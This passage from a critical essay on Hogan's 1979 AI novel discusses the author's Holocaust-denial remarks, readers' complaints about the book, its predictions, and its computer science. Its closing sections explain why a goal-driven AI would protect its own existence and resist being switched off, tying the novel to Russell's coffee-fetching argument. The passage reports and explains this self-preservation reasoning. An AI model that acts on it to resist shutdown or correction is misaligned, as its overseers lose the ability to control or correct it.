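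Hogan's statements about the Holocaust have hurt his reputation. In later years he spoke favourably of Holocaust denial as a form of "scepticism", and he maintained this argument in conversation with survivors. SF Encyclopedia calls his arguments abhorrent. *Books So Bad They're Good*, a post on the political community blog Daily Kos, describes him as a once popular and reliable writer whose career and reputation were seriously damaged when his views became known.

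Hogan's remarks do not explain this novel's modest standing, although some readers have surely avoided his books because of them. The novel came twenty-second in the Locus poll long before the remarks became an issue, and the encyclopedia that condemns them still calls the Giants series his best work and discusses several of his other novels.

In October 2025 a Goodreads reviewer raised a political objection to the book itself, citing an anecdote on page 165 about a young woman from Iowa who shoots five rebels in Gabon. The reviewer thought Hogan told the story approvingly, and saw in it a contempt for Africans that many readers in 1979 would have missed. Whether the charge is fair depends on how Hogan frames the anecdote, which need not express his own view. The reviewer also found so little feeling in the human characters that Spartacus was the only character worth rooting for.

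### Technical standing and recent comment

Hogan's reputation for technical knowledge gets some support from *Mind Matters* (Del Rey, 1998), his non-fiction survey of artificial intelligence. A general publisher trusted him to explain the field to the public, and he had evidently kept up his interest in it. But the book came nineteen years after the novel and from the imprint that had published his fiction, so it is poor evidence of what he understood in 1979 or of what specialists thought of him. Nor did writing about science at book length make him a reliable guide to it. His other non-fiction book was *Kicking the Sacred Cow: Heresy and Impermissible Thoughts in Science* (2004).

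Readers disagree about the novel's computer science. One LibraryThing reviewer consulted "my geek", who confirmed that Hogan knew what he was talking about. In August 2024 a Goodreads reviewer called the book "interesting premise, bad computer science". The reviewer complained that the scientists simply program in a survival instinct and that the machine then starts thinking for no particular reason about 70% of the way through. The second complaint has some force. Hogan explains at length how a program might learn common sense, but Spartacus's decisive leap from managing obstacles to recognising minds is much harder to explain.

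Many readers credit Hogan with predicting the technology of their own day. A Goodreads reviewer in 2017 pointed to an electronic "pad" on which a character takes notes, and a holographic war game that two institutions play over a network. Others mention the internet and mobile phones. Not all of these ideas were new. A space traveller in Clarke's 1968 novel *2001* has a "Newspad", and SF Encyclopedia credits Murray Leinster with foreseeing linked home computers in his 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe". Some of Hogan's predictions were also wrong. His twenty-first century is full of space colonies, and one 2025 reviewer noted that he failed to foresee how people would actually use computers.

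The same Goodreads reviewer made a much better case for the book's foresight. On page 86, before Dyer has thought of the experiment, Hogan writes that if the system acquired some overriding purpose, it would soon work out that "its own continued existence was an essential prerequisite" for achieving it. The reviewer compared this with a line from *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

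The two passages make the same argument. Suppose a machine's only goal is to deliver coffee and it can reason about consequences. If somebody switches it off, it can't deliver the coffee. Keeping itself running is therefore a step in the plan, like finding the kitchen, and the machine will take that step unless something else in its goals counts against it. It doesn't need to fear death or to have evolved, and the only self-awareness it needs is the knowledge that it is the thing carrying out the plan.

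This is a stronger reason to expect self-preservation than the one the 1999 reviewer found in the book, that intelligence leads to self-awareness and self-awareness to instinct. It also addresses the objection of the reader who thought it silly to program the instinct in, because almost any ambitious goal is likely to produce a survival drive without such programming.

A Goodreads reviewer made the comparison, which does not show that Russell knew the novel. Another claimed in 2020 that the book had inspired at least one academic research programme, but did not name it.
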